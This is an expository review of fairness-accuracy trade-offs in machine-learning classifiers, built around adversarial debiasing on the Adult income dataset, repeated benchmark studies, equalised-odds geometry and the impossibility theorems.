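Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up", which means requiring every group to reach a minimum rate instead of requiring equal rates. *OxonFair* (2024) describes a toolkit that can do this, for example by requiring a TPR of at least 0.7 in every group. It attributes levelling down to fairness methods maximising accuracy while enforcing equality. Lowering the better-off group's rate is often the way to equalise rates with the least loss of accuracy. The toolkit can also enforce demographic parity while preventing any group's rate of positive predictions from falling. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* combines a preference for equality with a minimum for each group, which rules out levelling down.

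On Adult, a natural minimum TPR would be men's original 63.3%. To reach it for women, the original model would have to identify 49 more of the 590 high-earning women, but adversarial debiasing added 2.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) notes that levelling up does not specify what has to reach the threshold, so anyone setting a minimum rate must still choose which rate to use. A minimum TPR might be enough for interviews, but loans would also need a limit on the FPR, because a lender could meet the minimum by approving almost every woman, including those who would default.

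## What repeated tests on Adult found

Zhang and colleagues trained each version of their model once, so their loss of 1.5 percentage points of accuracy may be typical of adversarial debiasing or partly due to chance. Other researchers have since tested the method on Adult with 10 to 50 repetitions. Their accuracy losses are hard to compare without a common measure of how much fairness improved.

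### A yardstick for lost accuracy

A classifier can lower its AOD by becoming less accurate. Fairea, a benchmarking method that Hort and colleagues published in 2021, uses this effect to set a baseline. According to Chen and colleagues, who use Fairea in their own tests, it takes a trained classifier, picks some of its predictions at random, and replaces them with the more common label. It then measures accuracy and fairness, and repeats this with larger shares of the predictions, from 10% up to 100%. The results form a line from the original classifier to one that gives everybody the same prediction. Any reasonable debiasing method should be more accurate than this baseline at the same level of fairness.

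On Adult, the more common label is the negative one. If Fairea overwrites a share m of the predictions, each positive prediction survives with probability 1 − m. Every group's TPR and FPR therefore shrink by the same factor on average, and so does AOD:

AOD after = (1 − m) × AOD before

accuracy after = (1 − m) × accuracy before + m × accuracy of always predicting negative

Zhang and colleagues' adversary moved AOD from −0.075 to −0.008 and lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%. To reach the same AOD, random overwriting would have to replace 89% of the original model's predictions. That would lower accuracy to 77.4%, one point above the 76.4% for always predicting a low income. The gap between the two methods is larger in balanced accuracy, where the debiased model scores 74.8% and random overwriting would score 53.0%. If random overwriting lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, as the adversary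 did, it would bring AOD no closer to zero than −0.063.

Fairea sorts results into five regions. A method that improves both accuracy and fairness is a "win-win", one that worsens both is a "lose-lose", and one that gains accuracy but loses fairness is an "inverted trade-off". A method that gains fairness but loses accuracy is a "good" trade-off if its result lies above the baseline and a "poor" one if it lies below. The original Adult result is a good trade-off, well above the baseline.

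The baseline is easy to beat, however, because it treats both groups alike. Overwriting a random 18% of the original model's predictions for men, and none for women, would match the adversary's AOD of −0.008 with about 251 extra errors, against the adversary's 249. But it would leave a TPR gap of 3.4 points in women's favour and an FPR gap of 5.0 points in men's favour, which partly cancel in the signed average. Its average absolute odds difference is 0.042, five times the adversary's 0.008. The adversary made both gaps small, which signed AOD alone would not show.

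Fairea also doesn't work for every fairness measure. Chen and colleagues could not use it for the difference in overall error rates, because that difference grows as the classifier gets worse. In Zhang and colleagues' test set, the original model's error rate is 10.3 points higher for men than for women. For a program that always predicts a low income, the difference is 19.1 points, since more men than women earn above $50,000.

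### Two tests with IBM's toolkit

Bellamy and colleagues ran the earliest of the repeated tests in 2018, when they introduced AIF360. They split Adult at random 25 times into training, validation and test data, and plotted balanced accuracy against AOD and three other fairness measures, once for sex and once for race. They published the results for adversarial debiasing as charts without a table, and used the toolkit's first release, so these results are now mostly of historical interest. The fairness measures varied much more from split to split than accuracy did, an observation that has held up well.

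Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2022. They compared 17 debiasing methods, counting variants separately, on eight tasks. Two of the tasks used Adult, one with sex as the protected attribute and the other with race. They started from seven kinds of model, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, and repeated each combination 50 times on new random splits. They use AOD to mean the average absolute odds difference.

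Over all eight tasks, adversarial debiasing had an average rank of 5 out of 17 for keeping accuracy and 13 out of 17 for reducing AOD, where only one method did worse. Chen and colleagues attribute the good accuracy to the method's design, since training lowers the prediction loss while hiding the group. But they used AIF360's implementation, whose default adversary weight of 0.1 is a tiny fraction of what Zhang and colleagues' schedule reaches. If Chen and colleagues kept the default, the adversary may have changed few predictions, which would preserve both the accuracy and the gaps. The method ranked somewhat better on demographic parity, at 10, which fits the earlier finding that AIF360's adversary pushes towards that criterion.

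Another reason for some caution about the accuracy ranking is that AIF360's adversarial debiasing trains its own small neural network, whatever model the researcher began with. When Chen and colleagues compare it with an unadjusted random forest, part of the difference in accuracy may come from the change of model.

For each task, they also counted how often each method achieved the best trade-off by Fairea's measure across 105 scenarios, one for each combination of model, accuracy measure and fairness measure. On Adult, adversarial debiasing came first or tied for first in 15% of scenarios for sex and 23% for race. No method exceeded 20% for sex, so 15% is a respectable result.

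The study's results across all methods and tasks are less encouraging, with a quarter of them lose-lose. Ordinary accuracy paired with AOD was the hardest combination, with a win-win or good trade-off in only 42% of cases. The figure was 59% for balanced accuracy (which Chen and colleagues call macro-recall) paired with the demographic parity gap. A debiasing method can therefore look considerably better or worse depending on which two metrics a researcher chooses.

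### When the true positive gap reversed

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, used Fairlearn's version of the method, aimed at equalised odds, with an adversary weight of 40. They compared it with an ordinary neural network trained on the same half of Adult. Accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.4%, a slightly smaller loss than in the original experiment. The error rates, which they round to whole percentages, changed as follows:

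| | FPR, women | FPR, men | TPR, women | TPR, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversary | 2% | 11% | 57% | 65% |
| With adversary | 6% | 9% | 63% | 55% |

The TPR of high-earning women rose by 6 points here, whereas it hardly changed in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Men's TPR fell by 10 points, so the method overshot, turning an 8-point gap in men's favour into an equal gap in women's favour. The FPR gap narrowed from 9 points to 3 but still favoured men.

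Signed AOD makes this look like a success:

before: ½ × [(0.02 − 0.11) + (0.57 − 0.65)] = −0.085

after: ½ × [(0.06 − 0.09) + (0.63 − 0.55)] = +0.025

Debiasing reduced the average absolute odds difference from 0.085 to 0.055, a fall of about 35%, compared with about 70% for the signed measure. The signed measure fell further because the gaps in true and false positive rates now have opposite signs and partly cancel when averaged. Balanced accuracy was almost equal before debiasing (77.5% for women and 77% for men), but afterwards it was 78.5% for women and 73% for men. The classifier no longer favours men much when predicting high incomes, but it is distinctly worse at telling high-earning men from other men.

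As the discussion of Fairlearn explained, an adversary without a hidden layer can miss this pattern. This may have happened here, but Krco and colleagues' list of settings gives only the adversary's weight, not its layers.

Their paper also contains a second set of gaps for these methods, which doesn't match the rates above. In that set, the FPR gap narrows from 7.0 points to 1.7 and the TPR gap widens from 3.8 to 5.7, so the average absolute odds difference falls from 0.054 to 0.037. In both sets, the FPR gap narrowed and the TPR gap didn't. With either set, the result beats Fairea's baseline, where random overwriting would have cut accuracy to between 81% and 82% for the same proportional fall in average absolute odds difference.

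### How much results vary between runs

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, a comparison from December 2025, puts numbers on the noise that Bellamy and colleagues saw in their charts. The researchers trained an ordinary neural network on ten random splits of Adult, with no fairness adjustment. For sex, the results were:

| | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.63% | 0.34 points |
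| Gap in positive prediction rates | 16.52 points | 0.91 points |
| Gap in TPR | 8.43 points | 3.20 points |

The TPR gap varied about nine times as much as accuracy, partly because it depends on a small number of high-earning women. In Zhang and colleagues' test set, which has 590 of them, sampling error alone gives the gap a standard error of 2.2 points.

A single run is therefore weak evidence of a small change in the TPR gap. If someone trained two of these unadjusted networks on separate splits, the difference between their TPR gaps would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Zhang and colleagues reported a fall of 7 points between one unadjusted model and one debiased model. They tested both models on the same people, which removes some of the noise, but several repetitions would have made the result much more convincing.

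Ganesh and colleagues found that how adversarial debiasing compares with other methods also depends on how it is trained. They reused the code from FFB, a 2023 benchmark by Han and colleagues that compared fairness methods under one group of training settings and combined the results from several datasets. Ganesh and colleagues instead trained the Adult models under seven settings, with race as the protected attribute. The settings varied in the network's layers, the learning rate (how large a step each update takes) and the batch size (how many records each update uses). Within each setting, they also varied the random seed, which determines the random parts of training, and used adversary weights of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8.

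No method performed best under all settings, and adversarial debiasing did not stand out under most of them. With very large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that usually performed best failed to converge, while adversarial debiasing still gave good fairness scores. A researcher who tested only that combination would have recommended adversarial debiasing, but would have recommended another method after testing only the combination used in FFB.

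Ganesh and colleagues conclude that most methods can compete once tuned properly, and that methods often appear to win because of the settings chosen. On Adult, however, the three methods they single out as excellent all add a penalty to the training loss and use no adversary. Their comparison also uses the best models each method produced over many settings and seeds. Developers choose models in much the same way, but this favours methods with erratic results, which will produce a few very good runs by chance. Testing the chosen models again on new data would show how many of them were really better.

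### Whose predictions change

Averages over repeated runs can be steady even when each run affects different people. Krco and colleagues checked this by training their debiased model ten times and comparing each version with the same unadjusted network. On average, a run changed the predictions for 7.42% of the people in the test data, but only 1.27% had their prediction changed in all ten runs.

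Out of every 1,000 people, debiasing changes the prediction for about 74 in a typical run, but for only the same 13 in all ten runs. If each run chose people independently at random, practically nobody would be affected in all ten, so the method does affect some people consistently. But about five in six of the people whose prediction changes in a typical run would have kept their original prediction in at least one of the other runs.

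More people are also affected than the totals in a confusion matrix suggest. Zhang and colleagues' published counts show only that at least 581 predictions (3.6%) changed, because opposite changes within the same cell cancel out. When Krco and colleagues trained for demographic parity instead of equalised odds, the average share of people affected rose to 11.55%, with 4.15% affected in every run.

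Ganesh and colleagues measured a similar effect using ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction differs between at least two models of similar accuracy. On Adult, ambiguity was 0.17 for ordinary training and 0.47 for adversarial debiasing, the highest of the seven methods they tested. Nearly half the people in the data could therefore get either prediction, depending on which adversarially debiased model a decision-maker used. Ambiguity rises with the number of models compared, so 0.47 is not the chance that retraining once would change a given person's prediction.

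Krco and colleagues argue that this arbitrariness is itself unfair. When someone loses a favourable prediction, often the only reason it happened to them and not to another person is the random seed used in training. The group error rates might be just as good if someone else had lost out instead. A practitioner who compares models only by accuracy and AOD would not notice that choosing between them also changes who loses a favourable prediction.

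The objection is weaker because ordinary classifiers are arbitrary too, as their ambiguity of 0.17 shows. Krco and colleagues also found that most debiasing methods mainly change the predictions about which the unadjusted model was least confident. The original predictions for people close to the threshold were already somewhat arbitrary, so those people had no strong claim to them. But the objection still partly holds, because adversarial debiasing nearly tripled ambiguity in Ganesh and colleagues' test. A decision-maker who adopts it for fairness also has more reason than most to care whether individuals can get an explanation.

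Krco and colleagues also tried to identify which kinds of people the methods affect. In one comparison, adversarial debiasing and another method appeared to target women with different marital statuses and levels of education. The pattern didn't hold when they retrained the methods and repeated the analysis, so nobody could have told the people affected in advance which characteristics would matter.

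Some people may get little benefit from any run, even when the overall gap between the sexes is small. With adversarial debiasing for demographic parity, the lower of the two sexes' positive prediction rates was 93% of the higher overall. Among people younger than about 26, this ratio was below 50% for nearly every method that Krco and colleagues tested. They suggest that the two sexes' labels are especially unbalanced at those ages.

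Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, point out that an organisation may need to change the balance between fairness and accuracy after deployment, for instance because a regulator tightens its rules. Methods that build fairness into training generally have to be retrained from scratch for each new balance, and Krco and colleagues' counts suggest that each retraining would also change which individuals are made worse off. Sakata and Fukuchi propose a method that trains once and can be adjusted afterwards, but they measure fairness by the demographic parity gap, so their tests don't show how well it would control AOD.

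### Why the tests disagree

The tests on Adult differ in almost every choice that a researcher has to make:

| Test | Protected attribute | Repetitions | Performance measure | Fairness measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Sex | 1 | Accuracy | TPR and FPR by group |
| Bellamy and colleagues | Sex; race | 25 | Balanced accuracy | Signed AOD and three others |
| Chen and colleagues | Sex; race | 50 | Accuracy and ten others | Absolute AOD and three others |
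| Krco and colleagues | Sex | 10 | Accuracy | TPR and FPR gaps; ratio of positive prediction rates |
| Ganesh and colleagues | Race | Several seeds in each of seven settings | Accuracy | Gaps for all three fairness criteria |
| *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* | Sex; race | 10 | Accuracy and AUC | Gaps in TPR and in positive prediction rates |

The names of the measures can also mislead. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* defines its "EO" gap as the TPR gap alone, which is equal opportunity, but calls it the equalised odds gap in an appendix. A reader who relied on that name might compare it with another paper's AOD, which averages the TPR and FPR gaps.

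The decision threshold has a large effect too. Bellamy and colleagues chose, wherever possible, the threshold that gave the highest balanced accuracy on validation data. Suppose a score correctly states each person's probability p of having a positive label, and the base rate is π. Predicting positive for that person adds p/π to the expected TPR and takes (1 − p)/(1 − π) from the expected true negative rate, apart from a factor that is the same for everyone. The prediction raises balanced accuracy when

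p/π > (1 − p)/(1 − π), which simplifies to p > π

On Adult, the best threshold is therefore about 0.24 for balanced accuracy and 0.5 for ordinary accuracy. Someone with a 30% chance of a high income gets a positive prediction only under the lower threshold. That threshold produces many more positive predictions and more false positives, which lowers ordinary accuracy and leaves more room for the groups' FPRs to differ. This may help explain why a baseline mentioned earlier had an AOD of −0.151, twice as far from zero as that of Zhang and colleagues' logistic regression. A debiasing method that starts at −0.151 has more unfairness to remove and will probably lose more accuracy in removing it.

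Data preparation matters for the same reason. Bellamy and colleagues processed the data for adversarial debiasing differently from the data for most other methods in their tests, and its models had different accuracy and fairness even before debiasing. Ganesh and colleagues suspect that preparation also explains some of LAFTR's weak results. FFB turns each category of a feature into a separate column, which gives the encoder many more inputs to compress. LAFTR did much better on COMPAS, the dataset with the fewest such columns.

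The same method can widen the TPR gap for one protected attribute and narrow it for another. The December 2025 comparison includes a simple penalty on the difference between groups' average scores, which aims at demographic parity. With sex as the protected attribute, the penalty cut the gap in positive predictions from 16.5 points to 1.3 but widened the TPR gap from 8.4 points to 20.2. With race, it narrowed both gaps, and the TPR gap fell from 9.3 points to about 2.2. A likely reason is that base rates on Adult differ more by sex. To equalise positive predictions, the model has to identify a much larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, which opens a new TPR gap in the other direction. The comparison gives only absolute gaps, so it doesn't confirm that the gap changed direction, but AIF360's version of adversarial debiasing reversed the TPR gap in this way in the demonstration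 with Orange.

The accuracy loss also depended on the attribute. The penalty reduced accuracy by 3.2 points for sex and 0.8 points for race, so an average of the two would be misleading.

### Adult's weaknesses and the newer census tasks

Repeating the tests more times can't remove the problems that come from Adult itself. In "Retiring Adult" (2021), Ding and colleagues argue that the dataset's peculiarities limit how far results on it apply elsewhere. One is the income threshold, which was far above the median income in 1994.

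Such a high threshold makes positive labels rare, which affects every number in the tests above. As a result, the useful range of accuracy is only about ten points wide, FPRs are low, and the TPR gap is noisy. A different threshold would change the labels, the base rates and the features that best predict a high income. It would therefore also change the starting gaps and the accuracy lost by closing them. The threshold was chosen when preparing a benchmark, so a result that depends on it is weak evidence about lending or hiring.

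Ding and colleagues built replacement tasks from the American Community Survey, a newer and larger census survey. The income task, as used in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, covers 195,665 people, more than four times as many as Adult after cleaning, with nearly equal numbers of women and men. It keeps the $50,000 threshold, but 41% of people earn more than that, compared with 25% in Adult.

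The same penalty on average scores was much cheaper there. For sex, the results were:

| | Adult | Newer income task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without penalty | 85.6% | 82.0% |
| Accuracy with penalty | 82.4% | 81.3% |
| Accuracy of always predicting negative | 75% | 59% |
| Share of the accuracy advantage lost | 31% | 3% |
| Gap in positive predictions, without and with penalty | 16.5 and 1.3 points | 10.3 and 1.0 points |

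On Adult, the penalty removed almost a third of the network's accuracy gain over always predicting a low income, compared with about a thirtieth on the newer task. The network had a smaller gap to close on the newer task, which explains part of the difference, but the gap was only about 40% smaller, while the loss in accuracy points was nearly 80% smaller. These figures come from a penalty aimed at demographic parity, so they don't show how much accuracy would be lost by using adversarial debiasing for equalised odds on the newer data. They do show that a loss measured on Adult may be several times too high for a very similar prediction task.

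On the newer data, the penalty again closed one gap but widened another, with the TPR gap for sex rising from 2.1 points to 5.4. The starting gap also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points over ten splits. A larger dataset evidently doesn't guarantee steady fairness measurements, because trained networks still differ from one another even when the test set is big enough to make sampling error small.

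Ganesh and colleagues tested adversarial debiasing itself on five of the newer census tasks, with race as the protected attribute. They plot its accuracy against its equalised-odds gap without tabulating the values, but they do report ambiguity, which rose on all five tasks. It rose from 0.26 with ordinary training to 0.49 with an adversary on the income task, and from 0.14 to 0.37 on the employment task. Individual predictions therefore depend on the training run in the newer data as well as in the 1994 data.

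## Why equal error rates can limit accuracy

In most tests on Adult where women's and men's error rates moved closer together, the classifier also became less accurate. Imperfect training may explain some of that loss, but equalised odds can reduce accuracy by itself because it restricts which error rates a decision-maker may choose for each group.

Hardt and colleagues show the restriction geometrically by plotting a classifier's results for each group as a point, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. The ideal is the top left corner, where the classifier finds everyone with a positive label and makes no false positives. A classifier that always predicts negative is at the bottom left corner, one that always predicts positive is at the top right, and one that guesses randomly is on the diagonal between them.

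### Where the two groups' options overlap

Suppose a decision-maker knows only a finished classifier's yes-or-no predictions and each person's group. She can still change a group's error rates by overriding some predictions at random. If she withdraws 10% of the group's positive predictions, the group's point moves a tenth of the way towards the bottom left corner. If she gives positive predictions to 10% of the people predicted negative, it moves a tenth of the way towards the top right corner. Overrides like these can move the point anywhere in the four-sided region whose corners are the bottom left, the top right, the group's original point, and the point she would get by reversing every prediction.

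Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same false positive rate (FPR) and true positive rate (TPR), so both groups must be able to achieve that pair of rates. In the unmodified logistic regression that Zhang and colleagues trained on Adult, women have an FPR of 0.025 and a TPR of 0.551, and men have 0.092 and 0.633. Neither group can reach the other's pair. Withdrawing men's positive predictions at random until their FPR matched women's would cut their TPR to 0.17. Giving women extra positive predictions at random until their TPR matched men's would raise their FPR to 0.20.

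The upper edge of the overlap follows two lines:

men, withdrawing positives: TPR = 6.91 × FPR

women, adding positives: TPR = 0.539 + 0.461 × FPR

The men's and women's lines cross at an FPR of 0.084 and a TPR of 0.578, which is the most accurate point that both groups can reach. The test set has 3.2 negative labels for each positive one, so raising FPR improves accuracy only if TPR rises by more than 3.2 points for each point of FPR. Along the men's line up to the crossing, TPR rises by 6.9 points for each point of FPR, so accuracy improves. Along the women's line beyond the crossing, TPR rises by less than half a point, so accuracy falls.

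To reach the crossing, the decision-maker withdraws about 9% of men's positive predictions and gives positive predictions to about 6% of the women predicted negative. On average, 241 men lose a positive prediction, which was correct for 180 of them, and 300 women gain one, but only 16 of them are high earners. These changes add about 387 errors overall and reduce accuracy from 86.0% to 83.6%.

The same kind of calculation gives the cheapest way to meet the other criteria:

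| Criterion | Cheapest random change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | No change | 86.0% |
| Equal opportunity | Withdraw 13% of men's positive predictions | 84.9% |
| Equalised odds | Withdraw 9% of men's positive predictions and give positives to 6% of women predicted negative | 83.6% |
| Demographic parity | Give positives to 19% of women predicted negative | 80.9% |

The criteria rank in the same order here, by how much they reduce accuracy, as they did for Hardt and colleagues' imagined lender. The way to meet equal opportunity with the least loss of accuracy is pure levelling down, since men lose positive predictions and no woman's prediction changes.

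### Why scores help and base rates still matter

Random overrides waste information because they treat someone just above the threshold like someone far above it. A decision-maker who has the scores can instead move each group's threshold. Each threshold gives a pair of false and true positive rates, and these pairs form the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. By choosing at random between two thresholds, she can also reach the points on the straight line between their two pairs.

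Under equalised odds, both groups share one point on the ROC plot, and that point can't be above either group's curve after any dips have been filled in with straight lines. The group whose outcomes are harder to predict therefore limits accuracy for both. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives the decision-maker a reason to collect better data about that group.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, measured how much each group loses when error rates are equalised, using ten random splits each of Adult, COMPAS and a newer census dataset. They scored performance as TPR minus FPR, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. In all 30 splits, the best rule with exactly equal error rates did as well for the harder-to-predict group as any threshold on that group's scores could, and only the easier-to-predict group lost anything.

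That measure, like balanced accuracy, gives both labels equal weight. Ordinary accuracy gives more weight to the more common label, which is another reason equal error rates can reduce it. Adult's test set has 8.2 low-earning women for each high-earning woman, but only 2.3 low-earning men for each high-earning man. Raising the FPR for women therefore improves accuracy only if their TPR rises more than 8.2 times as much, while for men it only has to rise more than 2.3 times as much. Even if women and men had identical ROC curves, the most accurate point for women would be at a lower FPR than for men, so any common point would reduce accuracy for at least one group.

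Unequal base rates are probably the larger problem on Adult. The unmodified model's balanced accuracy is almost the same for both sexes, which suggests that their ROC curves are close together, though the comparison covers only one threshold.

### A ceiling for every classifier

The geometry so far starts from one particular classifier. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, derive a ceiling on accuracy that applies to every classifier using the same features. Write π for the overall base rate, and assume it is at most ½. Then

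accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

= (1 − π) + π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR

Because π is no larger than 1 − π, replacing the weight on FPR with π can only raise the total:

accuracy ≤ (1 − π) + π × (TPR − FPR)

Let d be the largest TPR − FPR that any classifier could achieve with these features. This is the total variation distance between the feature distributions of people with positive labels and people with negative ones. Without any fairness requirement, accuracy is at most (1 − π) + πd.

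Now suppose that neither the TPR gap nor the FPR gap may exceed ε. The overall TPR is a weighted average of the two groups' TPRs. It can therefore exceed group 1's TPR by at most ε times group 0's share of the people with positive labels. Similarly, the overall FPR can be below group 1's by at most ε times group 0's share of the people with negative labels. After multiplying by π and 1 − π, these two allowances add up to sε, where s is group 0's share of the whole population. This gives

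accuracy ≤ (1 − π) + π × d₁ + s × ε

where d₁ is the largest TPR − FPR that any classifier could achieve within group 1. Swapping the groups gives

accuracy ≤ (1 − π) + π × d₀ + (1 − s) × ε

Both upper bounds hold, so the lower one is the limit. When ε is zero, the group with the smaller d determines this limit, which matches the geometric result.

Zhong and Tandon estimated these quantities for Adult with race as the protected attribute, comparing white people with everyone else. The base rate is 0.245, and people who are not white make up 13.8% of the data. The estimated d is 0.650 overall, 0.600 for white people and 0.551 for the others.

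| Largest permitted gap in TPR or FPR | Ceiling on accuracy |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.914 |
| 0.05 | 0.909 |
| 0 | 0.890 |

A moderate limit on the gaps between the groups' error rates barely lowers the maximum achievable accuracy. More than half of the total fall happens as the permitted gap shrinks from about 0.017 to zero, where the smaller group starts to determine the maximum. On these estimates, a decision-maker who accepts small gaps could keep most of the accuracy.

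But these ceilings are estimates. Zhong and Tandon trained small neural networks to tell the two labels apart, which gives lower bounds on d, so the true ceilings may be higher. All three fair classifiers they tested on Adult had accuracy below the ceiling.

This ceiling also can't explain the loss in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the protected attribute was sex. Their unmodified model has a TPR − FPR of 0.526 for women and 0.542 for men, so d is at least that large for each sex. With a permitted gap of zero, the ceiling for sex is therefore at least 88.8% on their test set. The unmodified model's accuracy is 86.0%, so the bound doesn't require any loss of accuracy.

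The bound is this high partly because of the step that reduced the weight on FPR. For the unmodified model, that step alone adds 3.5 percentage points. It adds nothing when the base rate is 50%, so the bound is more informative for balanced data than for the Adult dataset.

### What happens to precision

Equalised odds can also conflict with other things that people want from a classifier. One is equal precision. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. In a group with base rate p, true positives make up p × TPR of the group and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR, so

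precision = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, the group with the lower base rate has more false positives for each true positive, and its precision is lower. This happened when Zhang and colleagues debiased their model:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Without adversary | 325 of 445 correct (73%) | 2,062 of 2,759 correct (75%) |
| With adversary | 327 of 640 correct (51%) | 1,840 of 2,373 correct (78%) |

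Before debiasing, positive predictions were about equally reliable for men and women, but afterwards nearly half of the positive predictions for women were wrong.

Dividing correct positive predictions by mistaken ones makes the reason clearer:

correct / mistaken = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / FPR]

The first factor depends only on the data. It is 0.122 for women and 0.428 for men, or 3.5 times as high for men. For precision to be equal, the classifier's TPR/FPR must therefore be 3.5 times as high for women. In the unmodified model, TPR/FPR was 22.2 for women and 6.9 for men, or 3.2 times as high for women, so precision was nearly equal. Equalised odds requires TPR/FPR to be the same for both groups. Debiasing therefore removed the low FPR for women as unfair, although it had kept precision nearly equal.

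Whether equal error rates or equal precision matters more depends partly on whose position one considers. A lender that used the debiased predictions would find that about half of the women it approved defaulted, compared with 22% of the men, and would have a reason to trust approvals of women less or to charge women more. A woman who would repay her loan may care mainly that she has the same chance of approval as a man who would repay. Lower precision for women doesn't reduce that chance, but it may hurt her later if lenders respond to it.

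### The impossibility results

This conflict became well known through COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were labelled high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. Smola and Smola summarise the two proofs that followed in 2017 and explain why both sides could be right.

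Chouldechova's proof concerns yes-or-no decisions. The formula above shows why a classifier can't have equal TPRs, equal FPRs and equal precision in both groups when base rates differ, with two exceptions. Precision is 100% in both groups if there are no false positives, and zero in both if there are no true positives.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. They consider a score that is calibrated within each group. They also require people with a positive label to have the same average score in both groups, which we can call m₁, and people with a negative label to have the same average score in both groups, m₀. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so for each group

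p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

difference in base rates = difference in base rates × (m₁ − m₀)

If base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so everyone with a positive label must score 1 and everyone else must score 0. The exceptions are therefore equal base rates and perfect prediction.

These proofs rule out only exact equality, so a small deviation may be enough to avoid the conflict. In Smola and Smola's approximate version, a calibrated score must have at least one of the two gaps in average score as large as the difference in base rates multiplied by the average distance between score and label in either group. The difference in base rates on Adult is 0.19, so if the average distance were 0.2, one gap would have to be at least 0.04. Someone who would accept a gap of that size could have both calibration and approximate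 equality.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds too. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give a short proof. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, a group's rate of positive predictions is

FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

The two groups' rates therefore differ by the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR). This is zero only if the base rates are equal or the classifier does no better than guessing (TPR = FPR).

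In one example, a bank selects mortgage applications for closer review. Among 2,000 younger applicants, 10% would repay on time, compared with a third of 6,000 applicants with more work experience.

| | Positive prediction rate, younger / experienced | TPR, younger / experienced | FPR, younger / experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria met | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| Only equalised odds met | 34% / 43% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
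| Only demographic parity met | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 26% / 10% |

The bank can meet both criteria by selecting 30% of each group at random, but then applicants who would repay are no more likely to be selected than those who wouldn't. Bargh and colleagues, at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, are concerned about this because Dutch guidance on risk profiling recommends a test equivalent to demographic parity. Auditors can apply that test without knowing true outcomes, but a model with equal error rates may still fail it because base rates differ. Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend checking the base rates first.

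Smola and Smola also prove a limit on accuracy that links the two criteria. If a classifier satisfies equalised odds and the overall base rate is π, with π at most ½,

error rate ≥ π × (1 − gap in positive predictions / difference in base rates)

On Adult's test set, a classifier with exactly equal error rates and a 5-point gap between the groups' positive prediction rates can be at most 82.6% accurate. With no gap, the limit is 76.4%, the accuracy of always predicting a low income. Likewise, if base rates differ, a representation whose distribution is the same for both groups, both overall and among people with the same label, contains no information about the label.

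### Why demographic parity can reverse the gap in true positive rates

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, divide the gap in positive predictions into three parts. With each difference taken as men minus women, the gap equals

men's base rate × TPR gap

+ (1 − men's base rate) × FPR gap

+ difference in base rates × (women's TPR − women's FPR)

Applied to Zhang and colleagues' counts, in percentage points, this gives:

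| | From the TPR gap | From the FPR gap | From base rates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversary | 2.5 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 17.2 |
| With adversary | 0.3 | 0.4 | 9.3 | 10.0 |

If a classifier does better than guessing for women, the part from base rates can't be zero. To reach demographic parity, the other two parts would have to add up to a negative number, so women would need a higher TPR than men, a higher FPR, or both. The TPR gap reversed in this way in the Orange demonstration described earlier.

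Rivas and Frank saw the same reversal in their experiments on Adult. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on inputs slightly altered to mislead the models, with and without a limit on the gap in average scores. On unaltered test data, the limit reduced the logistic regression's gap in positive predictions from 18.5 points to 9.1. The TPR gap went from 17.3 points in men's favour to 3.0 in women's for the logistic regression, and from 8.7 in men's favour to 8.7 in women's for the network. These are averages of only three runs, and the gaps varied by four or five points between runs, so the reversal is clearer for the network. Balanced accuracy fell by 4.9 points for the logistic regression and 3.2 for the network.

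### Limits of the data and failures of the model

A measured loss of accuracy can include both errors that the data make unavoidable and errors that a better model would have avoided. Some errors are unavoidable even without a fairness requirement. If 30% of people with the same features earn above $50,000, any classifier that relies only on those features will be wrong about at least 30% of them.

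Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, extend this reasoning to fairness. If we knew each person's true probability of a positive label, the most accurate classifier would use a threshold of 0.5 for everyone. Under equal opportunity, the most accurate classifier uses a different threshold for each group:

men's threshold = 1 / (2 − λ / share of the population who are high-earning men)

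women's threshold = 1 / (2 + λ / share of the population who are high-earning women)

One raises λ from zero until the TPR gap is small enough. High-earning men are 20.0% of Adult's test set and high-earning women 3.6%, so a λ of 0.01 raises men's threshold to 0.513 and lowers women's to 0.439. Women's threshold moves almost five times as far because there are fewer high-earning women, so finding one more raises women's TPR by more.

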